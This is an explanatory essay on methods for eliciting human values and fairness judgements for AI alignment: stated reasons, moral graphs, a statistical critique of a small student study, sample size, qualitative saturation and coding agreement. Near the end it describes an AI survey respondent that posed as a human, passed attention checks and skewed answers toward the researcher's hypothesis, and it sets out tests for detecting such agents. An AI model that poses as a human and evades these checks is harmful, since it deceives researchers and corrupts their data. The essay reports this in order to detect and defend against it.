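| "They both worked all day." | Unclear, because this person misread the story |

A multiple-choice question would record these people as identical. The last one has made a mistake about the facts, and the researcher can correct it and ask again. For the others, the researcher can treat the reason as a hypothesis and test it by showing them the second story. If the first person still wants an equal split after the football match, then the emergency mattered less to her than she said. (Researchers have made similar comparisons of the weights that people state and the weights inferred from their choices about who should receive a kidney, which come up later.)

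AI developers can use reasons in the same way. When a rater compares two outputs for RLHF, the data usually record only which one she preferred. One rater may like an answer because it is accurate and another because it is polite. An annotator rationale, which is a note or highlighted passage that explains a label, can record the reason. In 2007 Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko had people highlight the parts of film reviews that showed whether the critic liked the film, and found that a program learned to classify reviews better with the highlights than without them. For its HelpSteer2-Preference dataset (2024), Nvidia collected written justifications alongside preferences between AI responses.

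A highlighted passage is fairly safe to use because anyone can check whether it supports the label. A rater's statement that she preferred an answer because it was respectful is harder to check. Developers can use such statements to find raters who misunderstood the task. But a model trained to give weight to stated reasons may learn what raters believe about their own preferences, including their mistaken beliefs.

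### Asking what people pay attention to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to get more reliable answers by changing the question. They define a value as a set of things that a person attends to when choosing and considers part of living well, not just useful for making the choice. Someone looking for a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second check reflects a value.

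In one study, researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three difficult messages to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and said what the chatbot should take into account in its reply. GPT-4 then interviewed them. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it and what that person would notice. GPT-4 then used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to, which participants could edit until they were satisfied.

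Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card, including some who started with a slogan like "Abortion is murder". The cards are more specific than the value words in most questionnaires. A card for "honesty" could be about admitting the limits of one's evidence, or about speaking from the heart even when it feels risky.

To combine the cards, the researchers then had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person in each story had become wiser. When most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values, which produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives a value more weight if it was judged wiser than other highly ranked values. Among women who had considered or had an abortion, the most common card was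 "Informed Autonomy", and it rose in the ranking as more people took part. About 89% of all participants felt that the process represented them well.

Asking for a story about a past choice is a sensible response to Nisbett and Wilson, because people may remember what they noticed even if they can't say how much it mattered. But the memory may be wrong, and the person still chooses which story to tell. GPT-4 also wrote the cards and the stories about becoming wiser, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. The 97% figure shows that nearly everyone could reach a statement they would accept, but it doesn't measure whether the statement was accurate. Most of the people in the Swedish park also accepted at least one statement that was the reverse of their own.

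In 2024 the researchers were training a model on a larger moral graph and did not yet know whether people would prefer using it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which they wrote with a wider group of co-authors, extends the approach from AI models to institutions and argues for richer descriptions of values than preferences or slogans can provide. The cards could be tested with the method Hall and colleagues used. A researcher could reverse one line on some participants' cards, see how many noticed, and then check whether the unaltered cards predicted what people chose in a new situation.

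## What did an eight-person study of stories and reasons show, and how could it be tested properly?

The café question came in four versions, with or without a story and with or without a request for reasons. Petrov, Lu and Beekman (2025), three students at Delft University of Technology, compared the same four conditions in *CrowdKing*, for a course project on crowd computing (giving small tasks to many online workers). They argue that the simple comparisons behind RLHF miss much of what people think about fairness. They wanted to know whether stories and written reasons would capture more of it without making the task too long.

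### Twelve dilemmas in four conditions

Eight participants each answered one dilemma per condition, out of three that the researchers had written for it:

| Condition | Possible dilemmas | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Food for groups of 40 and 20 people; $1 million for two neighbourhoods' parks; disaster relief for towns of 1,000 and 500 people | Proportional, equal |
| Story | A ruler divides grain between city and farms; decides whether to dig a second well; decides whether to send horses to a neighbouring kingdom | Proportional, equal |
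| Reasons | Grades for two students on a joint project; prize money for two relay runners; vaccine doses for elderly patients and essential workers | Proportional, equal |
| Story and reasons | A ruler decides who gets medical herbs in a plague, water in a drought or repairs after a flood | Proportional, equal, compromise |

The researchers called the options "proportional" and "equal". In the disaster relief question, for example, the proportional option gave the larger town twice as much money, and the equal option gave both towns the same amount.

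The stories were longer and put the participant in charge. In the grain story, the sovereign of Dhair has 700 tons to divide. An illness has left many city people unable to work, and they ask for 75% of the grain. The farmers warn that with less than 40% they might struggle to sow next year's crop, which could cause a famine for everyone. The sovereign can give the city 75% or the farmers 40%.

Petrov and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only one of the first ten could finish, because the server failed to save answers. After changing hosting provider, the researchers recruited five more people and then another three. The four conditions took about 10 to 15 minutes, and participants filled in a short questionnaire after each one. A software error made two answers to the stories unusable.

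### The answers and the researchers' conclusions

| Person | Baseline | Story | Reasons | Story and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proportional | Equal | Equal | Compromise |
| 2 | Proportional | Lost | Equal | Equal |
| 3 | Proportional | Equal | Equal | Compromise |
| 4 | Proportional | Lost | Equal | Compromise |
| 5 | Proportional | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| 6 | Proportional | Equal | Equal | Proportional |
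| 7 | Equal | Equal | Equal | Proportional |
| 8 | Proportional | Proportional | Equal | Compromise |
| **Total** | 7 proportional, 1 equal | 5 equal, 1 proportional, 2 lost | 8 equal | 4 compromise, 2 equal, 2 proportional |

Petrov and colleagues suggest that people fall back on a simple rule, such as more resources for more people, when a question has no context. They think that stories increase empathy and awareness of context, that writing reasons encourages reflection, and that the two together produced the most balanced decisions.

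The researchers call these findings preliminary and describe three limitations: the sample was small, differences between the scenarios may have pushed people towards particular options, and the study relied on participants' own accounts of their experience. They recommend a more controlled experiment. The differences between the scenarios are by far the most serious of these problems.

### Could the changes be chance?

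Because everyone answered in every condition, a statistical test can compare each person's answers with one another. The usual choice for two-option answers is the exact McNemar test, which counts only the people who changed. If the condition made no difference, a person who changed would be as likely to go from proportional to equal as from equal to proportional, like a coin landing heads or tails. When $b$ people change in one direction and $c$ in the other, with $b$ and $c$ unequal, the p-value is

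$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Six people gave usable answers to both the baseline and the story. Four of them went from proportional to equal and nobody went the other way, so

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

Four tossed coins would all land the same way up one time in eight. In the reasons condition, seven people changed their answer to equal and nobody changed back, so the corresponding probability is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016.

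The story could not have produced a significant result in this direction. One of the six people had already chosen the equal option in the baseline, so at most five could switch to it, and even if all five had, p would have been 0.0625. The two lost answers came from people who had chosen the proportional option in the baseline. If both had also switched, the count would have been six to zero and p would have been 0.031, so the software error may have determined whether the result passed the usual threshold of 0.05.

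This test is stricter than it needs to be. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated that it gives a false positive about 1% of the time on average in samples of 10 to 30 pairs, although it is supposed to allow up to 5%. They didn't calculate rates for samples of fewer than ten pairs. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split that occurred from the p-value. This gives 0.0625 for the story and 0.008 for reasons. With either version, chance is a poor explanation for the answers in the reasons condition, but the story result is unclear.

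In the combined condition, six people moved away from the proportional option and one moved towards it, which gives p = 0.125. But four of the six chose a compromise, which the baseline didn't offer.

### The dilemmas changed along with the conditions

No dilemma appeared in more than one condition, so a low p-value doesn't show that writing reasons caused the change. The baseline dilemmas were about dividing public resources between groups or neighbourhoods, while most of those in the reasons condition were about rewarding two individuals for joint work. Someone can consistently think that a town of 1,000 people needs more relief money than a town of 500, and that two students who did similar amounts of work should get the same grade. They might have given the same answers without being asked to explain them.

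The explanations support this reading. Four of the eight people got the dilemma about grades, and all four argued that the students' contributions balanced out. One wrote, "It is not like one did more than the other." This is the proportional principle applied to two people who contributed about equally. The researchers counted these answers as a move away from proportional fairness, but the four people may not have changed their principle.

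The story condition has a similar problem. Seven of the eight people got the grain story, including all five whose answers counted as "equal". For them, the equal option meant giving the farmers 40%, or 280 of the 700 tons, which still left the city with 60%. Their comments suggest that they were mostly trying to prevent a famine:

- Person 3 wrote that far more people would suffer if the city got what it wanted.
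- Person 7 worried that everyone might be ill in future if the farmers didn't get their 40%.
- Person 1 felt sorry for "them", presumably the people in the city, but wrote, "I wouldn't risk our own livelihood."
- Person 5 said the kingdom would need food next year too, but also sided with the farmers "because I'm from a little village too".

Person 8 got the story in which sending horses to the neighbouring kingdom could cause food shortages at home, and chose to keep them. The researchers counted this answer as proportional. So all six usable answers were for the option that protected the kingdom's food supply, which counted as "equal" in one story and "proportional" in the other.

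The study also shows little sign of the empathy that Petrov and colleagues describe. Person 1 felt sorry for one side but chose the other, and person 7 wrote that the story had kept feelings out of the decision. Petrov and colleagues quote person 7's remark as an example of what writing reasons can do, but it comes from the questionnaire about the grain story. Person 5's comment about villages suggests that an invented kingdom may not free people from their real loyalties.

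### Missing options

Only the combined condition offered a compromise, but people wanted other options in every other condition too. In the baseline, person 1 wanted to split the parks budget $600,000 to $400,000, but had to choose between $750,000 to $250,000 and an even split. Person 8 would have sent five horses, but the options were ten or none. Person 5 wanted to give more of the vaccine to essential workers, but could only split it evenly or give 80 of the 100 doses to the elderly. The even split was the closest option, so person 5's answer was recorded as "equal" even though they thought essential workers should get more.

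The rise in compromises from none to four may therefore come entirely from adding the button. Judging by their explanations, all four people who compromised had the story about medical herbs. (Some of the scenario numbers in the published data don't match what people wrote.) In that story, the ruler's own citizens will need at least 50% of the herbs, and three of the four gave 50% as their compromise.

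All eight participants agreed or strongly agreed at the end that their answers reflected their true preferences, including the three who had named a better option. Researchers therefore can't rely on this kind of rating to tell whether a question captured what people think.

Several smaller differences could also have affected the answers. The baseline asked which allocation was "better", while the other conditions asked which was fairer. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so practice, tiredness or curiosity about what the researchers wanted could have influenced the later answers. The questionnaires between conditions invited comments, so people had already begun explaining themselves before the reasons condition.

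Even the written reasons were sometimes hard to interpret. Person 7 apparently chose to rebuild a rich port, but explained that one town could rebuild itself and the other couldn't, which is an argument for helping the poorer town. The explanation used the poorer town's name for both towns, so there is probably a slip somewhere. Person 6 kept the herbs and suggested that if the neighbours objected, "we could invade them". This may have been a joke or an attempt to think like a medieval king, but it probably wasn't a considered view about fairness.

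The comments contain some support for asking for reasons. Person 3 said that having no space to write made decisions feel "a bit more rushed". This effect is plausible, and a better experiment could test it.

### Crossing stories with reasons

The main repair is to write one set of dilemmas and put every dilemma into all four versions, as with the café question. Researchers call this a two-by-two factorial design, because it combines two factors (story and reasons) that each have two levels (present or absent). They would assign people to the versions at random. Suppose that these shares of people favoured an equal split of the tips:

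| | No reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare question** | 40% | 45% |
| **Story** | 55% | 70% |

The story raises support by 15 points without reasons and by 25 points with them, so its main effect, the average of the two, is 20 points. Asking for reasons raises support by 5 points for the bare question and 15 for the story, a main effect of 10. The interaction is the difference between the story's two effects, 25 − 15 = 10 points. It matters to anyone who recommends combining a story with a request for reasons, because it shows whether the two together raise support by more than the sum of what each adds alone.

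All four versions need the same question and the same options. The simplest way to do this is to ask how much of the $90 Jon should get. People could then choose a split by hours, an equal split or anything in between, so nobody would have to settle for a figure because their preferred one was missing. A box for "someone else should decide" would cover people who don't want to set an amount.

The bare question also has to include the same facts as the story, such as the emergency and Mara's permission to leave. Researchers could add an intermediate version: "Two café workers share a day's tips. One worked eight hours. The other worked four because of a family emergency, and the first agreed to cover." Comparing this with the original bare question would show how much the facts matter. Comparing it with the story would show what names and narrative add once people know the facts.

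After people have answered, the researchers should check that the versions are information equivalent by asking what people assumed about things no version mentions, such as whether Jon often leaves early or is short of money. The same check would have been useful for the grain story, because a participant who didn't believe the farmers' warning about famine faced a different choice from one who did.

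People in the reasons conditions should write their reasons before choosing an amount, since reasons written afterwards can't affect that choice. At least two people should then sort the reasons by the principle they express, without seeing the chosen amount or knowing whether the writer read a story. "They did equal work" and "everyone deserves the same" would go into different categories, even though both lead to an equal split.

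### One answer per person or several

CrowdKing's design had one advantage, in that comparing people with themselves takes fewer participants to reach a given precision. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with data from 453 people who said whether the government should spend more on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. The estimated effect of the wording on support was 0.289 on a three-point scale (standard error 0.070) using only each person's first answer, and 0.278 (standard error 0.033) using both answers. Matching that precision with first answers alone would have required more than four times as many people.

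The risk is carryover, in which the first version affects the answer to the second. Random order doesn't always remove it. If half of the people see each version first, the estimate from both answers is on average

$$\text{true effect} + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is the average carryover among people who saw the bare question first, minus the average carryover among people who saw the story first. If both orders produce the same carryover, it cancels out. But suppose that the story raises support for an equal split by 10 points, and that people who read it first are still 6 points more favourable when they get the bare question, while the bare question leaves no trace. Then $\delta$ is −6, and the researchers would on average find an effect of 7 points instead of 10.

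Many researchers test for carryover and use both answers if they don't find any. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe because the test usually has less power (a lower chance of detecting a real effect) than the test of the main effect. When they added an artificial carryover of 0.20 points to one order in the welfare data, the test didn't detect it. They recommend arguing beforehand that carryover should be equal in both orders, then reporting how unequal it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Researchers can also still compare the separate groups' first answers, which carryover can't affect.

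In practice, carryover seems to be small on average. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, found little or no bias from repeated measurement across six studies. Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw later varied the design of six classic political experiments with 13,163 American adults. Their paper, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (2025), reports that measuring people repeatedly made effects slightly smaller, but still recommends it for most purposes because it increases precision.

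Requests for reasons may be an exception. People who have had to justify one answer may keep looking for justifications, whereas answering without giving reasons has no similar effect on later answers. The amount of carryover would then depend on which condition came first. A sensible compromise is to assign each person either to give reasons throughout or never to give them, while presenting everyone with several different dilemmas in random order, some bare and some as stories. Nobody would see the same dilemma twice, but each dilemma would appear in every version across the whole sample.

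### Several stories per condition

More participants wouldn't have solved CrowdKing's reliance on the grain story. Wells and Windschitl argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that when one example stands for a whole category, the "functional sample size" is one, however many people take part. They describe studies of whether jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults, which had typically filmed one child and one adult and had reached contradictory conclusions. When Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, they found much larger differences among witnesses of the same age than between the age groups. The earlier studies had mostly measured whether one particular child was more convincing than one adult.

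Likewise, a test that uses just the grain story shows only what people think about a threatened famine in Dhair. Stories can push answers in either direction, depending on their details. Jon, for example, could have left for the hospital or for a football match. If researchers write only stories in which the smaller share would cause a disaster, they will conclude that stories make people favour equality. They should include stories whose details favour a proportional split, and choose all the stories before seeing any answers.

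Methodologists disagree about how many stories are enough. Many have recommended dozens or even hundreds, so that the average applies to stories the researchers didn't use. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that five to ten can be enough if researchers choose them carefully to rule out other explanations, and that researchers should show the result for each story as well as the average. He reanalysed an experiment that used 20 pairs of stories to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. On average they did, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair in which a man cut himself, deliberately or while chopping vegetables, and Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

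Each position makes sense for a different question. Five to ten dilemmas would be enough to find out whether the story effect depends on famines and emergencies. Estimating the effect of stories in general would take many more dilemmas, because the result would depend on which stories the researchers happened to write.

### How many people

The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman sets out the arithmetic. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With $N$ people split evenly between two conditions, the standard error of the difference, measured in standard deviations, is $2/\sqrt{N}$. Setting $d$ equal to 2.8 of these gives

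$$N = \left(\frac{5.6}{d}\right)^2$$

For d = 0.5, the uncorrected average for moral framing effects, the study needs about 125 people in total, or about 63 per group. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data raises this to 64 per group. For d = 0.22, the average after correcting for publication bias, the study needs about 325 per group.

A two-by-two design can estimate both main effects with the same people, because everyone contributes to the comparison between story and bare question and to the comparison between reasons and no reasons. The interaction is harder. It compares two differences, each based on half of the sample, so its standard error is $4/\sqrt{N}$, twice as large. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times as many people, and one half as large takes sixteen times as many:

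| What the researchers want to detect | Total people if the main effect is d = 0.5 | If it is d = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of story or reasons | 128 | 650 |
| Interaction as large as the main effect | 512 | 2,600 |
| Interaction half as large | 2,048 | 10,400 |

An earlier post on Data Colada, the blog where Simonsohn writes, gives the same fourfold increase for a common special case. If 100 people are enough for a two-group study to detect an effect, testing whether a second factor eliminates that effect takes at least 400.

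A study that is too small can exaggerate the interaction as well as miss it. With just enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a main effect, the chance of detecting an interaction half as large is only 10%. Estimates that did reach statistical significance would, on average, be more than three times the true size of the interaction. A researcher who got such a result might recommend combining stories with reasons when most of the apparent benefit isn't real.

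These totals assume one answer per person on a continuous scale, such as the number of dollars for Jon. If people could only choose between an equal split and a split by hours, the researchers would need about 75 people per group for d = 0.5 and 390 for d = 0.22, assuming that opinion was evenly divided overall. Collecting several answers from each person would reduce the number of people needed, though differences between the stories would add some uncertainty back.

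Researchers could reasonably recruit about 650 people, test the two main effects and report the interaction with its margin of error, without treating a non-significant result as proof of no interaction. They would need the sample of 2,600 only if they had a practical reason to know whether asking for reasons changes the effect of a story, such as deciding whether to pay thousands of raters to write reasons.

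## What can a small online qualitative sample establish?

Suppose a researcher can't afford 650 people. Instead, she asks eight people online how they would split the tips and why. What she can learn depends on her aim:

| Aim | Example | Are eight people enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a view exists | Somebody thinks Mara should decide | Yes |
| Map the range of views | The reasons people give for an equal split | Partly, because rare reasons may not come up |
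| Estimate how common a view is | The share of people who favour an equal split | Only very roughly |
| Show that a frame changed answers | The story made people favour an equal split | Only if the effect is enormous and nothing else differed |

A small sample is best at showing that a view exists. In CrowdKing, several people asked for an option that wasn't on the list, and one such request is enough to show that the list was incomplete.

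### The chance of meeting a view

If a share $p$ of the population holds a view, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen people holds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 10% of people hold a view, a sample of eight has a 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, chance of including at least one of them. A researcher would need 29 people to raise that chance to 95%.

| Share who hold the view | Chance of meeting it among 8 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
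|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 5 |
| 25% | 90% | 11 |
| 10% | 57% | 29 |
| 5% | 34% | 59 |
| 1% | 8% | 299 |

Finding the full range of views is harder. If five unrelated views are each held by 10% of people, a sample of eight people has a 6% chance of including all five, and a sample of 29 has a 79% chance.

The formula also assumes that everyone who holds a view mentions it. If only half do, a view held by 10% is as hard to find as one held by 5%.

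Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, object to planning studies with formulas like this one. The formulas require a random sample and an estimate of how common the view is, and qualitative researchers usually have neither. That is a good reason not to treat 29 as a target sample size, but the formula is still useful for judging how much to infer when nobody in a small sample mentions a view.

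### How common is it?

Seven of the eight people in CrowdKing chose the proportional option in the baseline. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that would choose it runs from about 47% to nearly 100%. If the true share were 47%, seven or more people in a sample of eight would choose it only about 2.5% of the time. So the result is compatible with both an evenly divided population and a nearly unanimous one.

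If all eight participants share a view, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that holds it still goes down to 63%, and if none of them express it, the interval goes up to 37%. Estimating a share to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 385 people. Even then, the interval accounts only for random sampling error. If people who sign up for surveys differ from everyone else, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate for people who sign up, but not necessarily a more accurate one for the whole population.

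### When to stop interviewing

Qualitative researchers usually justify their sample size by saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new themes. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, measured when this happened in 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria, most of whom did sex work. The interviews covered how women discuss sex and how honestly they report it to researchers. The team labelled ideas in the transcripts with codes, in batches of six interviews.

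The 30 interviews in Ghana produced 109 codes. The first six interviews contained 80 of them (73%), and the first twelve contained 100 (92%). Adding 30 interviews from Nigeria required only five new codes, four of which were variations on existing ones. The first six interviews also contained 34 of the 36 codes that applied to the most women overall.

These percentages leave out any idea that none of the women mentioned. By the formula above, twelve interviews have only a 72% chance of including a view held by one person in ten. Saturation at twelve interviews therefore suggests that researchers have found the common ideas, but not every idea.

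Hennink and Kaiser reviewed later tests and found similar numbers. Most studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, but most also interviewed similar people about a narrow topic, usually in health. Understanding a theme took more interviews than finding it. In one study of HIV patients, nine interviews contained 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand them. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) likewise suggests nine interviews for finding themes and 24 for understanding them.

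Guest and colleagues warn that twelve interviews probably won't be enough if the participants are varied, the data are poor or the topic is vague. All three problems could arise in an online study where eight strangers type short answers about fairness.

The psychologists Braun and Clarke reject saturation as a general rule for sample size. They argue that researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, so a new reading can always produce another theme, and deciding when to stop is a judgement. Guest and colleagues accept that they could find more themes in their interviews, but think this unlikely if the same people analysed them for the same purpose. Braun and Clarke's objection is strongest for studies that look for deeper meanings, and matters less when a researcher only wants to know whether anybody said that Mara should decide.

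Kirsti Malterud and two colleagues proposed an alternative in 2016, which they call information power. The more relevant information each participant provides, the fewer participants a study needs. Researchers can manage with fewer people if they have:

- a narrow aim
- participants chosen for their experience of the topic
- an established theory to build on
- good conversations with participants
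- a plan to study a few cases in depth instead of comparing many.

This approach doesn't give a sample size, but it explains why a researcher could learn more about tips from eight long interviews with café workers than from eight short answers from the general public. *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?* (Sim, Saunders and colleagues, 2018) argues that every way of setting the sample size in advance, from rules of thumb to formulas, rests on questionable assumptions.

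### One-line answers and interviews

Guest and colleagues' interviewers asked 16 main questions, had 14 more ready in case an answer left out a topic, and asked people to expand on important points. A researcher who collects answers through a text box on a web page can't follow up this way. If someone types "It's only fair", the researcher never learns whether they mean fair to Mara, fair to Jon or fair given what the two had agreed.

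We can therefore learn little about typed answers from the research on saturation. Hennink and Kaiser even excluded a study in which people listed items, because lists aren't comparable to the stories people tell in interviews.

Short answers also make it hard to tell why someone left an idea out. Guest and colleagues point out that people who don't mention an idea may still hold it and think it important. Suppose three of eight people mention Jon's need for money after reading the story, and nobody mentions it when asked the question without the story. The story may have changed what people cared about, or it may only have reminded them to mention something they already cared about.

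Typed answers have some advantages. Everyone gets the same question, there is no interviewer to impress, and the low cost allows a larger sample. A researcher could interview a few people to find out which reasons they give, then survey a large sample, asking about each reason directly.

### Sorting answers into themes

Before counting reasons, a researcher has to decide which answers give the same reason. She usually reads some of the answers, writes a list of codes such as "nobody's fault" or "equal effort", and applies them to all the answers. She can then group related codes into a broader theme. Guest and colleagues wrote a definition for each code, with examples and rules for when to use it.

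A second person then codes some of the same answers, and the researcher measures how well the two agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had applied the code at random, but as often as they actually did.

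Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 answers mentions need, and each says yes to 20. They agree on 12 of the yeses and 72 of the noes, so they agree 84% of the time. Chance would produce agreement on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.50. Guest and colleagues discussed any code that scored 0.5 or below and revised its definition. Their overall kappa was 0.82. With eight answers, kappa is too unstable to be much use, since a single disagreement can lower it from 1 to 0.6.

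Two careful coders can agree on every answer even when the categories are poor. Suppose a researcher codes the café answers as either "arithmetic" or "empathy", and counts any mention of Jon's father as empathy. Someone who wrote "his father was ill, so he had no choice" would be counted, but may have been thinking about blame and felt no particular sympathy. Only people who read the story know about his father, so this rule will make stories appear to increase empathy.

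The number of codes a researcher uses also affects how much agreement a study reports. Guest and colleagues have met researchers who use more than 500 codes, while others find four or five themes in a large set of interviews. A researcher with one broad code for "fairness" could report that eight people agree, when narrower codes could have separated the same answers into eight different views.

Researchers can also broaden existing codes to cover new ideas. Guest and colleagues changed the core definitions of ten codes during their analysis, and seven of the changes made the code broader. A broader code covers remarks that might otherwise have needed a new one, so saturation seems to occur sooner.

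Researchers can reduce these problems by having somebody who doesn't know the hypothesis sort the answers from scratch. They can also publish the full answers so others can try different categories.

### Who answers online

Many people on online panels such as Prolific take surveys often. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of about 800 people on Prolific by the sociologists Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, in which 40% had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. Such people may well have seen the trolley problem before and learned what researchers tend to ask next.

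Researchers use attention checks to remove people who aren't reading. Participants in the 2026 study *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life* had to copy the highlighted word "fiSH" with the same capitalization. The researchers excluded 69 of 509 people for getting it wrong or leaving it blank. Removing 14% of a sample can change the results if those people hold different views from the rest, and some of them may have been real people who mistyped the word.

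### Answers written by AI

About a third of the people Xu and her co-authors surveyed said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. Most of them used it only sometimes, usually for help expressing their thoughts. AI-written answers were more neutral and abstract than human answers collected before ChatGPT's release. This is a serious problem for a study of reasons, because AI could make people's reasons look more alike and more considerate than they are.

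*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. This is a warning sign but doesn't prove that they used AI, since some may have been pasting notes or copying the question into a translator.

AI can also take a survey with no human involved. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that had an invented age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. If such a program inferred that a researcher expected stories to make people more generous, its answers could produce that effect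 in the data.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up an account on a panel that checks identities and watches for suspicious patterns. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is fair. Westwood showed that AI could take surveys undetected, but did not show how often this happens.

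The best evidence on that comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. (This is Grace Zhang, not the sociologist Simone Zhang.) They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then used the five most effective tests on seven platforms:

| Source | Failed at least one of the five tests |
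|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (through CloudResearch) | 41.0% |

The figure for Prolific was not significantly higher than the figure for people tested in person. Some failures elsewhere may also have come from real people who pasted text or looked up answers.

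Prolific funded a study that found even less AI use. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest and that outside researchers can't examine its detection tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, which probably lowered the figure. Still, both studies found by far the most suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk, so the choice of platform matters.

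Even a low rate of AI respondents matters when researchers read every answer closely. If 6% of respondents were AI, a sample of eight would have a 39% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.94^8). The researcher might then report the AI's answer as a distinct human perspective.

The most effective test for detecting AI agents in Zhang and colleagues' study measured how answers were typed. It flagged answers that appeared too quickly, too evenly or with too few keystrokes, and caught every AI agent that had only general instructions, without flagging anyone tested in person. Other useful tests included hidden instructions that only software would read and questions that are easier for AI than for people. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the people tested in person failed them.

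An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed those it attempted, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. This cost protects surveys only until AI gets cheaper, so Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly. Their tests may also miss people who use AI to improve their own answers. To limit this, researchers can ask participants not to use AI, block pasting or request a voice recording. They can also write clearer questions, since many AI users in the Prolific survey said they used it when the instructions confused them.

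### Interviews conducted by AI

AI can also ask the questions, which makes long interviews with large samples affordable. Anthropic tested this with 1,250 professionals, using its AI model Claude. Claude drafted an interview plan for researchers to edit, talked to each person for 10 to 15 minutes and helped analyse the transcripts (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports a much larger project. In one week in December 2025, Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users, in 159 countries and 70 languages. It asked everyone the same set questions and chose follow-ups based on their answers.

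A sample of this size will almost certainly include even very rare views among the kind of people interviewed. If it were random, it would miss a view held by one user in 10,000 less than 0.1% of the time. The follow-up questions also overcome the main weakness of typed one-line answers.

The size of the sample doesn't make it representative, though. Only people with Claude accounts could take part, and Anthropic acknowledges that they are probably early adopters who are more excited about new technology. Among participants, 18.8% most wanted AI to help them do better work. The margin of error is only about 0.3 percentage points, but the figure could be very different among people who don't use Claude or who ignored the invitation.

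The interviewer's questions can also affect the results. Claude asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Many people began with productivity, but when Claude asked what they hoped this would give them, they talked about time with their families or other goals outside work. The follow-up may have uncovered what they really wanted, but it may also have suggested that a good answer should be about something deeper than productivity. Claude then assigned each person's main wish to one category, so the share who wanted "professional excellence" depended partly on how far it had pressed them and how it interpreted their answers.

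Using AI to code the answers also doesn't remove the problem of categories. In a separate study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic reported that people agreed with Claude's labels 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the category. As the kappa example shows, 84% agreement can be less impressive than it sounds. Accuracy can also vary a lot between labels, as it did for Chen and colleagues' model, so researchers need to check each category separately.

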